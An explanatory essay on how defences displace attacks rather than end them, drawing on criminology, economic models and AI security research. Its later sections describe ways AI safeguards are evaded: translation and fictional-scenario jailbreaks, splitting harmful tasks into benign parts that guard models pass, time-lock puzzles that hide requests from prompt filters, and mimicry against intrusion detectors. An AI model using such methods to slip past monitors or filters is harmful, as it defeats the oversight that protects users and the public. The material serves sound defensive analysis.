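# How defences change the mix of attacks instead of ending them

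## What does it mean for a defence to move attacks instead of stopping them?

In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros, small programs embedded in Office documents, in files from the internet. Criminals commonly used macros to install malicious software, according to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*. Proofpoint, an email-security company, reported in *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* that many attackers switched to file types the block did not catch, though some kept sending macros.

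When a filter, a safeguard or a ban makes one way of attacking fail, it may stop attacks or only move them. Criminologists call this movement displacement and have studied it since at least the 1970s, mostly for burglary, robbery and car theft. People who run spam filters, social platforms and AI models now face their own versions of it.

Attacks do not always move. *The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, summarises a review by the criminologists Guerette and Bowers of 102 evaluations of crime prevention. Researchers in those evaluations looked for displacement 572 times and saw it in 26% of cases. In 27% they saw the opposite, a fall in crime that the measure had not targeted, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. It is less clear how far these findings apply to computing, because nearly half of the checks looked for movement to another place,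 which matters little to someone who attacks over a network. Only 49 looked for a change of method, and 11 of those found one.

### The terms, with a mail filter as the example

Suppose a company's mail filter checks 100 scam messages in a week. Ninety are crude, and ten closely resemble invoices from the company's real suppliers. One crude message and four fake invoices get through.

The attack mix is the share of attacks that falls into each class of method, and it depends on whether all attacks are counted or only successful ones. In this example, fake invoices make up 10% of all attacks but 80% of successful ones. Residual attacks are those that still succeed with the defence in place, which here are the five messages that got through. The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, or 5% in this case. The false positive rate is the share of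 legitimate activity that a defence wrongly blocks or flags. If the filter also blocks 20 of the 10,000 honest messages that arrive that week, its false positive rate is 0.2%.

The fake invoice is a legitimate-looking attack, meaning its observable features are common among honest users. As early as 2003, Smith, Wolanin and Worthington warned in *e-Crime Solutions and Crime Displacement* that if banks check only payments above a threshold, thieves may take large sums through many small payments.

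The senders of the 95 blocked messages may change their method, target, time or place, for instance by writing a better invoice or mailing a company with no filter. This is called displacement. If they give up instead, it is called attrition. A sender who notices the block and rewrites the message is an adaptive attacker, meaning one who changes the attack in response to the defence, unlike a sender who mails one text to a million addresses and never looks at the results. Adapting does not always take much skill, because attackers copy each other. Proofpoint later observed that one group would adopt a new technique and several others would be using it within weeks or months.

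In AI, the typical attack of this kind is the jailbreak, an input meant to make a model give help that it is trained to refuse. One well-known type recasts a refused request as a scene in a story. A jailbreak's attack success rate (ASR) means little without the rules for which answers count as successes and what counts as one attempt. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a common rule under which an attacker's goal counts as reached if any of up to K answers passes. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, that chance is 1% for one try and about 60% for ninety, even though the attack is no better.

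### The kinds of displacement

Smith and colleagues list six kinds of displacement from the criminological literature and apply each to computer crime:

- Time: fraudsters move their transactions to the busiest hours, when a true alert sits among many false ones and staff reach it late.
- Place: attackers pick victims in countries where network security is weak or the penalties for computer crime are low.
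- Target: large banks buy software that spots odd transactions, and thieves turn to small firms that cannot afford it.
- Method: a fraudster who cannot break strong encryption uses another person's keys, or obtains keys under a false name.
- Type of offence: a thief who cannot get past a login check threatens the account's owner with violence.
- Offender: police arrest some hackers, and others who learned the same techniques in online chat rooms take their place.

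Most of these were only possibilities when Smith and colleagues wrote. They had a few real cases, such as robbers forcing people to withdraw money from cash machines, but said there was not yet systematic evidence on electronic crime.

The last item on the list is also contested. In *Defining Displacement*, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls it replacement, and keeps the word displacement for changes offenders make to keep offending. The distinction matters because a defender who sees a new method after a wave of arrests may be facing old attackers who adopted it or new ones who always used it, and the two call for different responses.

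Several kinds of displacement can also happen together. *Displacement*, Hesseling's review of 55 studies, gives the example of a burglar who moves to another neighbourhood, uses new tactics there and works at a different hour. One change can also force another, since a new target may require a new method. A change of method affects the attack mix most directly, because the mix sorts attacks by method. The other kinds can still alter it, because a defender who watches only one system no longer sees the attackers who move to another.

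### Why the observed mix can change

When the mix of attacks shifts after a defence is introduced, it is often because attackers have switched methods. The mix can also shift because less able attackers give up, or because the defender's instruments now record different things. The table illustrates each possibility, starting from 100 attempted attacks, of which 80 are crude and 20 look legitimate.

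| | Crude | Legitimate-looking | Total | Legitimate-looking share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the defence | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| After, if 60 crude attacks cease | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| After, if 30 crude attacks become legitimate-looking | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| As logged, if the filter drops 60 crude attacks unrecorded | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50% |

The share of attacks that look legitimate rises from 20% to 50% in every case. Under attrition, nobody has switched, and the company faces as many legitimate-looking attacks as before. Under switching, it faces two and a half times as many. Raw counts distinguish these two cases, so they are worth publishing along with shares. But the rows for attrition and a gap in the log have the same counts, even though attackers are still sending all 100 attacks when the log has a gap.

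Researchers have to track the attackers themselves to establish that they switched methods. Smith and colleagues describe a Canadian study of payment-card fraud by Mativat and Tremblay, which covered a sharp rise in card counterfeiting between 1992 and 1994. Mativat and Tremblay found that the counterfeiters were different people from the criminals who used to alter stolen cards, with different skills and contacts. The rise therefore didn't come from the older group moving to the newer technique.

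Attrition is easier to document when attackers have names. In *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues studied criminal groups that lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. They looked at 17 groups that were running public "leak pages", where they list victims, when the authorities or security companies acted against them. Seven groups stopped operating, eight continued and two came back under a new name. Those that continued typically listed fewer victims than before. This is decent evidence that many groups stop, but a leak page identifies a group and not its members, so if some members of the seven joined other groups, that would be counted as attrition too.

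The choice of judge can change the measured mix of attacks even when the attacks, models and answers stay the same, as an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows. They ran eight jailbreak methods against three openly available models and had several automatic judges score the answers. One judge counted any answer without a stock phrase of refusal as a success. Another was a language model that checked for refusal and also graded how specific and convincing the answer was. Translating requests into less widely used languages succeeded in 144 of 150 cases by the phrase check, but in only 4 by the language model's grading. The team read 50 of the final answers from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. For a method based on fictional scenarios, the counts were 99 and 56. If these two methods were the only ones in use, translation would make up 59% of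 successful attacks by the phrase check and 7% by the language model's grading.

A company that installs a new classifier is in a similar position, because it changes its defence and the way it measures attacks at the same time. Real displacement can also be missing from the figures. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing points out that offenders may move to a jurisdiction that shares no data, or to an offence that victims seldom report.

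### Three claims that need different evidence

People arguing about displacement tend to conflate three claims: that the attack mix changes, that total harm does not fall, and that measured safety overstates real safety. Each can be true while the others are false.

To show that a defence changed the mix of attacks, researchers need counts of each class of attack before and after it was introduced, measured the same way both times. They also need some idea of what would have happened without the defence. Hesseling warns that researchers tend to attribute a rise in another crime to displacement, when the cause may be a changed population of offenders, new opportunities or a general trend.

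Total harm depends on how many attacks remain across all classes and how serious they are. Britain made steering locks compulsory in new cars at the start of the 1970s. New cars fell from 20.9% of stolen cars in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973, but the overall theft rate stayed roughly constant because thieves took older cars. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49*, part of a manual for crime analysts, calls this one of the few documented cases in which displacement wiped out most of the gain, at least in the short run. The same chapter describes a better result in Germany, where motorcycle thefts fell from about 150,000 in 1980 to about 50,000 in 1986 once thieves riding without helmets stood out. Car thefts rose by about 6,000 over the same years, and bicycle thefts ended below where they had started. Even if all the extra car thefts were displaced motorcycle thefts, they would offset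 only a small part of the fall of about 100,000.

The mix of attacks can change a good deal while harm falls. Hesseling reports that robberies dropped from 266 in 1982 to 21 in 1985 after 1,300 London post offices put up security screens. Failed attempts increased, mostly because robbers tried threatening staff with guns through the screen. This shift towards firearms is a harm that a count of completed robberies leaves out, but it hardly cancels a fall of more than nine-tenths.

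Whether measured safety overstates real safety depends on how well a test reflects actual use, so neither the mix of attacks nor their total can settle it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as an estimate, much like a survival rate in a medical trial. What it estimates depends on the definition of success, the range of harmful goals that attackers have, and the conditions under which they work. Two ASRs support a conclusion about safety only if they accurately estimate comparable quantities. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse last year's jailbreaks, then tests it on the same ones. The ASR falls because the model does better on that test. Whether the model is safer in use depends on what attackers send this year, so the evidence has to include a comparison of the test set with current attacks.

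Such a gap can also open without displacement, when attackers keep using the same method. In the main benchmark of Nguyen and colleagues, none of 50 plainly worded harmful requests succeeded against Llama 2, an older open model. When the team sent the same 50 requests 100 times each, the language-model judge scored half of the requests as successful attacks, though some of the answers were incoherent or off the subject.

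## When do attackers switch methods, and when do they give up?

Someone whose usual attack stops working can try another method or stop. Economists would treat this as a choice between payoffs. Each method i has a chance of success p_i, a value v_i to the attacker if it works, and a cost c_i that the attacker pays either way. On average, one attempt earns

p_i · v_i − c_i

The attacker picks the method for which this figure is highest, or does nothing if it is negative for all of them. Most defences lower p for one method. Some raise c, for example by requiring a different phone number for each new account, and some lower v, for example by letting a bank reverse a transfer days later.

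### A worked example

Suppose 100 attackers make one attempt each. Method A costs 10 per attempt, succeeds half the time and brings in 100 when it works. Method B costs 15, succeeds one time in five and also brings in 100. A nets 40 on average and B nets 5, so everybody uses A, and 50 attacks succeed.

A new defence then cuts A's chance of success to 5%. Attackers now lose 5 per attempt with A, but still earn 5 with B. If all 100 switch to B, 20 attacks succeed. An analyst who assumes that they will keep using A forecasts only 5 successes. Suppose instead that B costs half of the attackers 25 rather than 15, perhaps because they lack a skill it needs. Those 50 would lose 5 per attempt with B, so they give up. The other 50 switch to B, and 10 of their attacks succeed.

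| | Attempts with A | Attempts with B | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the defence | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| After, if nobody reacts | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| After, if everybody switches | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| After, if B costs half of them too much | 0 | 50 | 10 |

The defence is worth having in every case, because no more than 20 attacks succeed once it is in place. But the number that succeed is still two or four times the forecast of 5.

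With these numbers, a stronger defence can also do worse than a weaker one. A remains more profitable than B as long as it succeeds more than 15% of the time. If the defence cuts A's success rate to 16%, everybody keeps using A and 16 attacks succeed. If it cuts the rate to 5%, everybody switches to B and 20 succeed. Attackers earn slightly less with B, 5 instead of 6, because its extra cost outweighs the gain from its extra successes. But that extra cost doesn't help the victims, who suffer four more successful attacks.

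Once attackers have switched to B, further defence against A is wasted. B is barely profitable, so the defender could end the attacks by raising its cost by a little more than 5 or cutting its chance of success to below 15%.

The model assumes that attackers know these figures, but real attackers have to learn them, so some will keep trying A for weeks and some will never hear of B. The model also sets the payoff from doing nothing at zero. Someone who could earn a decent wage will give up sooner than the model predicts, and someone with debts may hold on longer.

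### What the formal models add

In the example, p and c are fixed, but attackers can often improve their chances by reworking an attack. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this choice. A classifier is a program that sorts items, such as emails, into harmful and harmless by their features. The adversary can alter each feature at a cost, and looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets a harmful item through. If that set costs more than the item is worth, the adversary leaves the item alone. The defender works out the likely changes in advance and adjusts the classifier to catch the altered items. The paper uses spam as its test case and assumes that each side knows a great deal about the other. In this model, the cost of switching depends on how far an attack is from what the filter accepts, which is one reason attackers tend to switch to behaviour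 that looks more ordinary.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) studies a defender who announces a rule before anyone responds to it. People change the features they present if being accepted is worth more to them than the effort or money the change takes. Suppose a payment service accepts accounts that score 60 or more, and an account is worth the trouble of adding up to ten points, but no more. People with true scores as low as 50 can then get in. The service can go back to accepting only people with true scores of 60 or more by raising the bar to 70. But this also burdens honest customers who score between 60 and 70, because they must now raise their scores to get in.

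Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, asked why most people ignore much of the security advice they get and still come to no harm. They argued that an attacker who works at scale usually can't tell in advance which targets will yield money, so an attack has to be profitable on average over everyone it reaches. If one account in 500 would yield 1,000 and the rest nothing, an attempt earns 2 on average. If each attempt costs 3, nobody makes it, even though the rich accounts are unprotected. Many of the methods that attackers could in theory switch to are probably unprofitable for this reason. This also means that a method can come into use without any change in defences, if attempts become cheaper or attackers find a way to identify the profitable accounts.

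### Finite and growing attack surfaces

Whether attackers can switch also depends on how many working methods are left. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) study whether a defender who keeps finding and repairing an AI system's weaknesses ever fixes them all. The answer depends on the attack surface, the set of all attacks the system is open to.

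If the attack surface is finite, the defender eventually finishes if three strong conditions hold. Each unrepaired attack must have at least a fixed chance ε of being discovered in every round of testing, every discovery must lead to a repair that works, and no later update may undo an earlier repair. With N attacks, the chance that any remain after t rounds is then at most N(1 − ε)^t. For 1,000 attacks and a 5% chance of discovery, 225 rounds are enough to be 99% sure that none remain.

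The result is weaker when the attack surface grows, as when longer conversations and new tools let attackers do things that were impossible before. Majumdar and Chavan prove that the defender still repairs each attack eventually, but there may never be a time when all of them are repaired. For example, if the defender works through an endless list of attacks in order, repairing one per round, the fortieth stops working after forty rounds. Every other attack on the list is also repaired eventually, but after any round some attacks still work. A persistent attacker therefore always has another attack to switch to, though it may be hard to find.

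Defenders finish far sooner when each repair covers a whole family of related attacks. Suppose each round of testing finds one of 1,000 possible attacks at random. By Majumdar and Chavan's formula, a defender who repairs only the attack just found needs about 7,500 rounds on average to repair them all. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each discovery lets the defender repair the whole family, the average drops to about 29 rounds. Such repairs should also reduce displacement, because the easiest switch is often to a close variant of the attack that just failed.

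### When it pays to stop searching

Majumdar and Chavan then turn to the attacker's incentives. They use a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other sees it before responding. The defender chooses how fast to discover weaknesses, at rate m, and how fast to repair a system after a break-in, at rate μ. The attacker chooses how much effort to spend on searching. If the attacker finds a weakness first, it yields v per unit of time until the defender repairs it. The attacker gives up once

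m · μ ≥ v · r / c

where r is how quickly a unit of effort finds a weakness and c is what that effort costs. Majumdar and Chavan illustrate this with v = 4 and r = c = 1, values they did not take from real attacks. The product of the two rates then has to reach 4. A defender who starts with both rates at 1 faces a 50% chance of a break-in, and can make the attacker stop by doubling both rates or by quadrupling one.

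Counting attempts can mislead a defender in this game, because attempts can rise even as break-ins become less likely. With the same values and the repair rate held at 1, if the defender raises the discovery rate from 0.25 to 1, the chance of a break-in drops from 75% to 50%. But the attacker's best response is to search a third harder, because the race has become closer.

Stopping the attacker completely may also cost more than it is worth. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's cases, the defender's cheapest course is to spend more on both discovery and repair and still accept a one-in-three chance of a break-in.

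The attacker in this game has no other method or target to move to. Adding one can lower the discovery rate at which the attacker leaves. At the starting values, the attacker earns 1 from searching. Suppose attacking another system would earn 0.5. With the repair rate still at 1, the attacker switches to that system when the discovery rate reaches about 1.7, although attacks on the original system stay profitable until the rate reaches 4. The defender sees the attacks stop whether the attacker has switched or given up.

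### How often criminals switch

Criminologists have the largest body of evidence on when attackers switch methods and when they give up. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* and found displacement about as often as diffusion of benefits. But a breakdown in Guerette (2009), *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, shows that the balance depends heavily on what kind of movement the evaluators checked for.

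| Kind of movement | Checks | Displacement seen | Diffusion seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 | 100 |
| Type of offence | 140 | 36 | 22 |
| Target | 80 | 26 | 19 |
| Method | 49 | 11 | 6 |
| Time | 31 | 11 | 5 |

Diffusion was more common than displacement only for place. Across the other four kinds, which matter most on a network, evaluators saw displacement in 28% of checks and diffusion in 17%. Displacement still appeared in only a minority of those checks, but the claim that it is no more common than diffusion does not hold for these four kinds.

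The counts are also rough. Guerette explains that the reviewers recorded anything "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and that many of the evaluations had weak designs. The best evidence on the size of displacement comes from 13 evaluations that had enough data to compare it with the measure's direct effect. On average, displacement to nearby places was smaller.

Some of the cases are closer to computer crime. Guerette reports that new identification procedures in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, and that researchers found no displacement to a range of other crimes they considered plausible alternatives. After New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, crime at the machines fell clearly, with no sign that robbers had moved to banks or other victims. In the model's terms, the next-best method was apparently not good enough for most of these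 offenders.

Diffusion needs a further explanation, because a measure that affects only method A should not reduce the use of method B. Guerette's explanation is that offenders don't know exactly how far a new measure reaches, so they overestimate the risk elsewhere or decide that the whole line of crime has become too much trouble. On this account, they misjudge B's chance of success. Burglars can correct that error only by taking a real risk, whereas someone who sends messages through a filter can often find out what it misses with almost no risk or effort. If Guerette is right, diffusion should be rarer and shorter-lived against automated attacks. The crime evaluations did not test this.

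### Gas and suicide in Britain

Evidence from outside crime suggests that people do not always switch methods when one is removed, although sceptics of such measures argue that sufficiently determined people will always find another way. Clarke and Mayhew tested this claim in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (1988), using suicide figures from the years when suppliers gradually removed poisonous carbon monoxide from the gas piped into British homes. Domestic gas accounted for 40% of suicides in England and Wales in 1963, or about 2,300 deaths, and for almost none by 1975. Over the same period total suicides fell from 5,714 to 3,693, while they continued to rise in most other European countries.

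The total therefore fell by about 2,000, nearly as much as deaths by gas did. Deaths by all other methods rose by fewer than 300. Even if substitution caused the whole rise, it replaced only about an eighth of the deaths by gas. Clarke and Mayhew concluded that blocking an opportunity can prevent even a deeply motivated act.

Other researchers found more substitution in some groups. *The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) showed that suicide by gas fell in every age and sex group from 1960 to 1971, while suicide by other methods generally rose, markedly in some groups. *Method Availability and the Prevention of Suicide* (Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel) found that rising overdose deaths partly offset the fall among women and younger men.

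Scotland and the Netherlands are harder to explain. When suppliers there made gas safer, deaths by gas almost disappeared, but total suicides fell by only about 10% in Scotland and rose by about 31% in the Netherlands. In *Crime as Opportunity*, a follow-up to their British study, Clarke and Mayhew judged that suicides by other methods were rising anyway, which masked the benefit. This is plausible, but anyone defending the original finding would have to make the same argument.

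A larger comparison offers some independent support. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 62 studies from 26 countries on restrictions of gas, pesticides, medicines and car exhaust. Suicide by other methods rose in several countries after the gas supply changed, including by 28% in England and Wales on the review's standard comparison, which uses different years from Clarke and Mayhew's. But if people were substituting, other methods should have risen most where the restricted method fell most. Lim and colleagues tested this by fitting a line across 29 restrictions. Its slope would be −1 if other methods fully replaced the restricted one and 0 if the two were unrelated. The slope was −0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.14.

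Complete replacement is very unlikely as a general pattern, but the data are still consistent with replacement of up to a quarter. The comparison is only between the years before and after each restriction, and does not adjust for earlier trends.

These findings are a weaker guide to how fraudsters or hackers behave. Lim and colleagues point out that many suicide attempts are impulsive, so a delay can save a life, whereas a criminal business can use a delay to prepare.

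### Hijackings and payment cards

Terrorism is a less hopeful case, since terrorists plan ahead and have many possible targets. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, analysed several kinds of attack together over time so they could detect whether one kind rose as another fell. After airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell sharply, but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Airport metal detectors don't protect people elsewhere, and a group that wants hostages for bargaining or publicity can get much the same by taking them somewhere else. In the model's terms, v was similar for both methods and the defence changed p for only one.

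Payment card fraud is the closest of these cases to computer crime. A chip makes a card much harder to copy for use in a shop but does little to stop someone who types a stolen card number into a website. After British banks introduced chip cards with PINs in the mid-2000s, counterfeit fraud in shops became less attractive and fraud on remote purchases grew. People often cite this as a textbook example of displacement.

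The rise in online fraud after banks introduced chip cards is weaker evidence of switching than it looks, because online shopping was growing quickly in the same years and some of the rise would have happened without chips. To separate the effect of chips from that growth, researchers would need to measure fraud as a share of online spending and compare countries that introduced chips at different times. Even then, they would not know whether the same thieves had changed method, because online fraud may have attracted newcomers, as card counterfeiting did in Canada.

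### Measuring displacement against the gain

A count of how often displacement occurs does not tell a defender whether it cancelled the benefit. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, devised the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) for this purpose:

WDQ = (D₁/C₁ − D₀/C₀) / (R₁/C₁ − R₀/C₀)

R is the number of crimes in the area that received the measure, D the number in a nearby area where displaced crime would probably go, and C the number in a similar area that neither the measure nor any displacement should affect. The subscript 0 means before the measure and 1 means after. Dividing by C adjusts for changes that happened everywhere.

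If the measure reduced crime in its target area, the denominator is negative. A positive WDQ then means diffusion of benefits, and a value above 1 means that the nearby area gained more than the target area. A negative WDQ means displacement, which was smaller than the target area's gain if the value is between 0 and −1 and larger if it is below −1. If the measure did not reduce crime in its target area, these interpretations do not hold.

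Guerette works through a case from Lancashire in England, where police and other agencies tackled crime in a poor neighbourhood of mostly rented homes. They combined stricter enforcement with better lighting and fencing and with work among young people. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the neighbourhood and from 178 to 157 nearby, while they rose from 308 to 318 in the comparison area. The calculation is

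WDQ = (157/318 − 178/308) / (110/318 − 207/308) = (−0.084) / (−0.326) ≈ 0.26

Guerette reports 0.411 for this case, but the counts in the guide give 0.26. Both values indicate that the nearby area also benefited, though by less than the target area. Guerette also estimates the total number of crimes prevented. If crime in both areas had risen by 3%, as it did in the comparison area, they would have had about 398 crimes between them. They had 267, which is about 131 fewer.

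Wheeler and Ratcliffe (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, point out that the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) has no simple standard error and varies widely when the counts are small. They propose using differences between counts instead. If crimes occur independently, the standard error of a difference is roughly the square root of the sum of the counts. In Lancashire this gives about 18 for each of the two areas. The fall of 97 in the target area is far too large to be due to chance, but the fall of 21 nearby could easily be. The data therefore support a real reduction in the target area without much displacement, but leave it uncertain whether the benefit spread to the nearby area.

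The same calculation works for methods of attack if method A replaces the target area, method B replaces the nearby area, and an unaffected kind of attack serves as the comparison. In the worked example, if the comparison stays constant and every attacker switches from A to B, the WDQ is −1 for attempts but −0.4 for successes, because B works less often than A. If half of the attackers give up and the other half switch, the figures are −0.5 and −0.2. An analyst therefore has to state whether the quotient measures attempts or successes.

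Choosing what to count as B is harder. Criminologists can usually draw a ring around a neighbourhood, but an attacker on a network can go almost anywhere, which leaves few groups of users out of reach to serve as a comparison. The quotient also treats all crimes as equally serious. Guerette advises checking severity separately, because a fall in burglaries may not make up for a rise in armed robberies.

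### What makes switching more likely

Guerette expects committed offenders to switch and casual ones to stop. Career criminals, people who steal for money and people who need to pay for drugs have a strong reason to look for another opportunity. If a local supermarket improves its security, a shopper who occasionally steals there is unlikely to travel to a distant one instead. In London, police closed streets and patrolled heavily around a prostitution market, and researchers found little evidence that the women who worked there had moved elsewhere. Many had sold sex there because it was an easy way to make money, and they gave it up once it became risky and difficult.

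Offenders who switch tend to move to nearby places, similar targets and familiar techniques, because anything else takes time to learn and carries unknown risks. Computer attackers are less tied to places, but they still need skills. If they can buy a new technique or copy it, as the groups that Proofpoint followed copied each other, they avoid much of that time and risk. In the worked example, this would lower the cost of B from 25 to 15 for the attackers facing the higher cost, and successes would rise from 10 back to 20.

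How much a defence blocks affects whether attackers switch methods or give up. Guerette notes that displacement is more likely when a measure is too narrow or rests on a poor understanding of the problem. A measure that stops one technique but not a similar one leaves the attacker an obvious alternative.

Most of these expectations come from theory. Guerette warns that researchers have tested few of them directly, including the idea that offenders move to the places they know best.

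Even determined offenders need time to find and learn another method before they can switch. Someone who measures attacks a month after a new defence may therefore conclude that attackers have given up when they are still looking for another method. Most evaluations of crime prevention follow events for less than two years after a measure begins.

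## Why do the attacks that survive tend to look like ordinary use?

A filter sorts requests by what it can measure, such as their wording, length or time of arrival. It cannot measure the sender's intention. If attacks and honest requests look alike on every feature the filter uses, it cannot catch many attacks without also blocking many honest people.

### A ceiling on what a filter can catch

Suppose a company sorts the requests to its AI model into plain questions, technical questions and messages written in some kind of code.

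| Kind of request | Share of honest requests | Share of attacks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 40% | −30 points |
| Technical | 25% | 30% | +5 points |
| Coded | 5% | 30% | +25 points |

Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart two such distributions are. For any group of requests, compare the share of attacks that fall into it with the share of honest requests that do. TV is the largest difference that any group gives. Here that group is technical and coded requests together, which make up 60% of attacks and 30% of honest requests, so TV is 0.3. In symbols,

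TV(A, H) = max over S of |A(S) − H(S)| = ½ · Σ |A(x) − H(x)|

where A(S) is the share of attacks in group S, H(S) is the share of honest requests in it, and the sum runs over every kind of request x. TV is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

Whatever method a filter uses, it ends up flagging some group of requests S. Its detection rate, the share of attacks it flags, is A(S), and its false positive rate is H(S). No group has a larger gap between the two than TV, so

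detection rate − false positive rate ≤ TV

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) derives the same bound from Le Cam's lemma, a standard result that the two error rates of any such test add up to at least 1 − TV. The paper is about telling AI text from human text, but the argument works for any two distributions.

With a TV of 0.3, a company that accepts false positives on 1% of honest requests can catch at most 31% of attacks. A better classifier cannot exceed this limit unless it measures something new.

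Filters often catch a much smaller share of attacks than the 31% ceiling. With the shares in the table, the best filter under the 1% limit flags a fifth of the coded messages and catches only 6% of attacks. A filter gets close to 31% if 30% of attacks are of a kind honest users never send and the other 70% look exactly like honest requests.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a filter catches 31% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest requests. If a million requests include 100 attacks, it catches 31 of them and flags about 10,000 honest requests, so only about one flag in 320 is correct.

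The base-rate problem is that when attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. Axelsson illustrates this in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

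Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, with two intrusions that leave ten records each. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, its false positive rate has to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% are real. The detection rate matters much less. If it falls from 100% to 70% while the false positive rate stays at 1 in 100,000, 58% of alarms are still real. Axelsson doubted that staff would keep responding if half the alarms were false, but he had to rely on studies of power stations and factories because nobody had tested this in computer security.

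The problem gets worse as attackers give up. If a defence drives off 90 of the 100 attackers, the same filter catches about three attacks and still flags 10,000 legitimate requests. The filter then doesn't seem worth keeping, even if the attackers would come back without it.

### What hardening leaves behind

A defender who can accept only so many false positives will block whatever is most common among attacks relative to honest use. In the table, that is coded messages. If the company decides it can do without them and blocks them all, what remains depends on what their senders do next.

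| | Plain | Technical | Coded | TV | Share of these attacks caught by flagging 1% of honest requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks before the block | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.30 | 6% |
| After, if the senders give up | 57% | 43% | 0% | 0.18 | 1.7% |
| After, if they switch to plain requests | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.05 | 1.2% |
| After, if they switch to technical requests | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0.35 | 2.4% |

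The last column counts the honest requests flagged in addition to the coded ones. It falls in every case, even when nobody switches, because the block has already used the company's best clue. Each later round relies on weaker clues, so it flags more honest requests for each attack it catches.

Hardening tends to push attacks towards ordinary use, but it does not always lower TV. If all the attackers who used code switch to technical requests, the attacks as a whole become more distinctive than before. Defenders may get a new clue when attackers all move to the same place.

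Attackers can also deliberately make their attacks look like ordinary use. Fawcett observed in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that spammers have a strong interest in making spam impossible to tell apart from legitimate mail.

### Mimicry

Wagner and Soto's *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002) is an early formal account of how attackers make their attacks look like ordinary use. The paper examines detectors that learn how a program normally behaves and raise an alarm when it does something unusual. These detectors were meant to catch new attacks, which a list of known attacks would miss.

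In their formal test, an undetected attack exists exactly when some sequence of actions that the detector accepts as normal also achieves the attacker's goal. A computer can check this quickly for the detectors they studied.

Wagner and Soto tried this on a real detector that compared every run of six consecutive actions with a record of normal behaviour. The detector caught an existing attack in its original form, and their program at first found no version that would pass. They then removed the steps that never appeared in normal use and padded the rest with idle ones. After a few hours they had a sequence that the detector's rules would accept. It had eight useful steps among more than a hundred others, and it made one harmful change fixed in advance, whereas the original had given the attacker free control of the machine.

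The experiment shows that mimicry is possible, but it is weaker evidence of how common or practical mimicry is. Wagner and Soto tested one attack against one detector on one operating system, and they checked the final sequence against the learned record without running it as a live attack. They also assumed the attacker knew how the detector worked and roughly what it had learned.

### When honest and dishonest people ask the same thing

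Some attacks look like honest use even though the attacker isn't imitating it. An administrator checking a company's network and an intruder who has just broken into it may ask an AI model the same question in the same words. This is the dual-use problem, where the same information serves good and bad purposes. For such questions, the total variation distance (TV) between the two groups' texts is 0, so a filter that reads only the text has to let both through or block both.

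If one in 500 people who ask a question is dishonest, refusing to answer turns away 499 honest people for each dishonest one. Whether to refuse depends on how severe the harm could be and on whether the honest askers, such as security workers, can get vetted access instead. Refusing may be right if the answer could help someone cause mass deaths, but is probably wrong if it could help them send a nuisance email.

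The same difficulty arises when a harmful project breaks down into harmless parts. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues point out in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that someone who knows how the parts fit together can request each one separately. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested this with 253 harmful tasks, and three guard models (AI models that screen requests) labelled about 97% of the separate parts as benign. These labels were arguably correct, since the parts were designed to be harmless in isolation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) separates direct harm, which is visible in a single message, from harm that appears only when a monitor combines several messages. It also gives no credit for flagging a conversation too early, so a monitor cannot score well by flagging every conversation from the start.

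### What the impossibility proofs assume

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some AI models, no efficient filter on incoming prompts can stop every harmful request. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that is quick to seal but takes a long computation to open. An attacker seals a harmful request inside a prompt that looks innocent. The model has enough computing time to open it, but the filter doesn't because it has to run much faster than the model.

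Unlike the TV bound, this limit arises because the filter can't do the necessary computation. An observer with unlimited time could open the puzzles and tell the two kinds of prompt apart, so the TV between them may be high.

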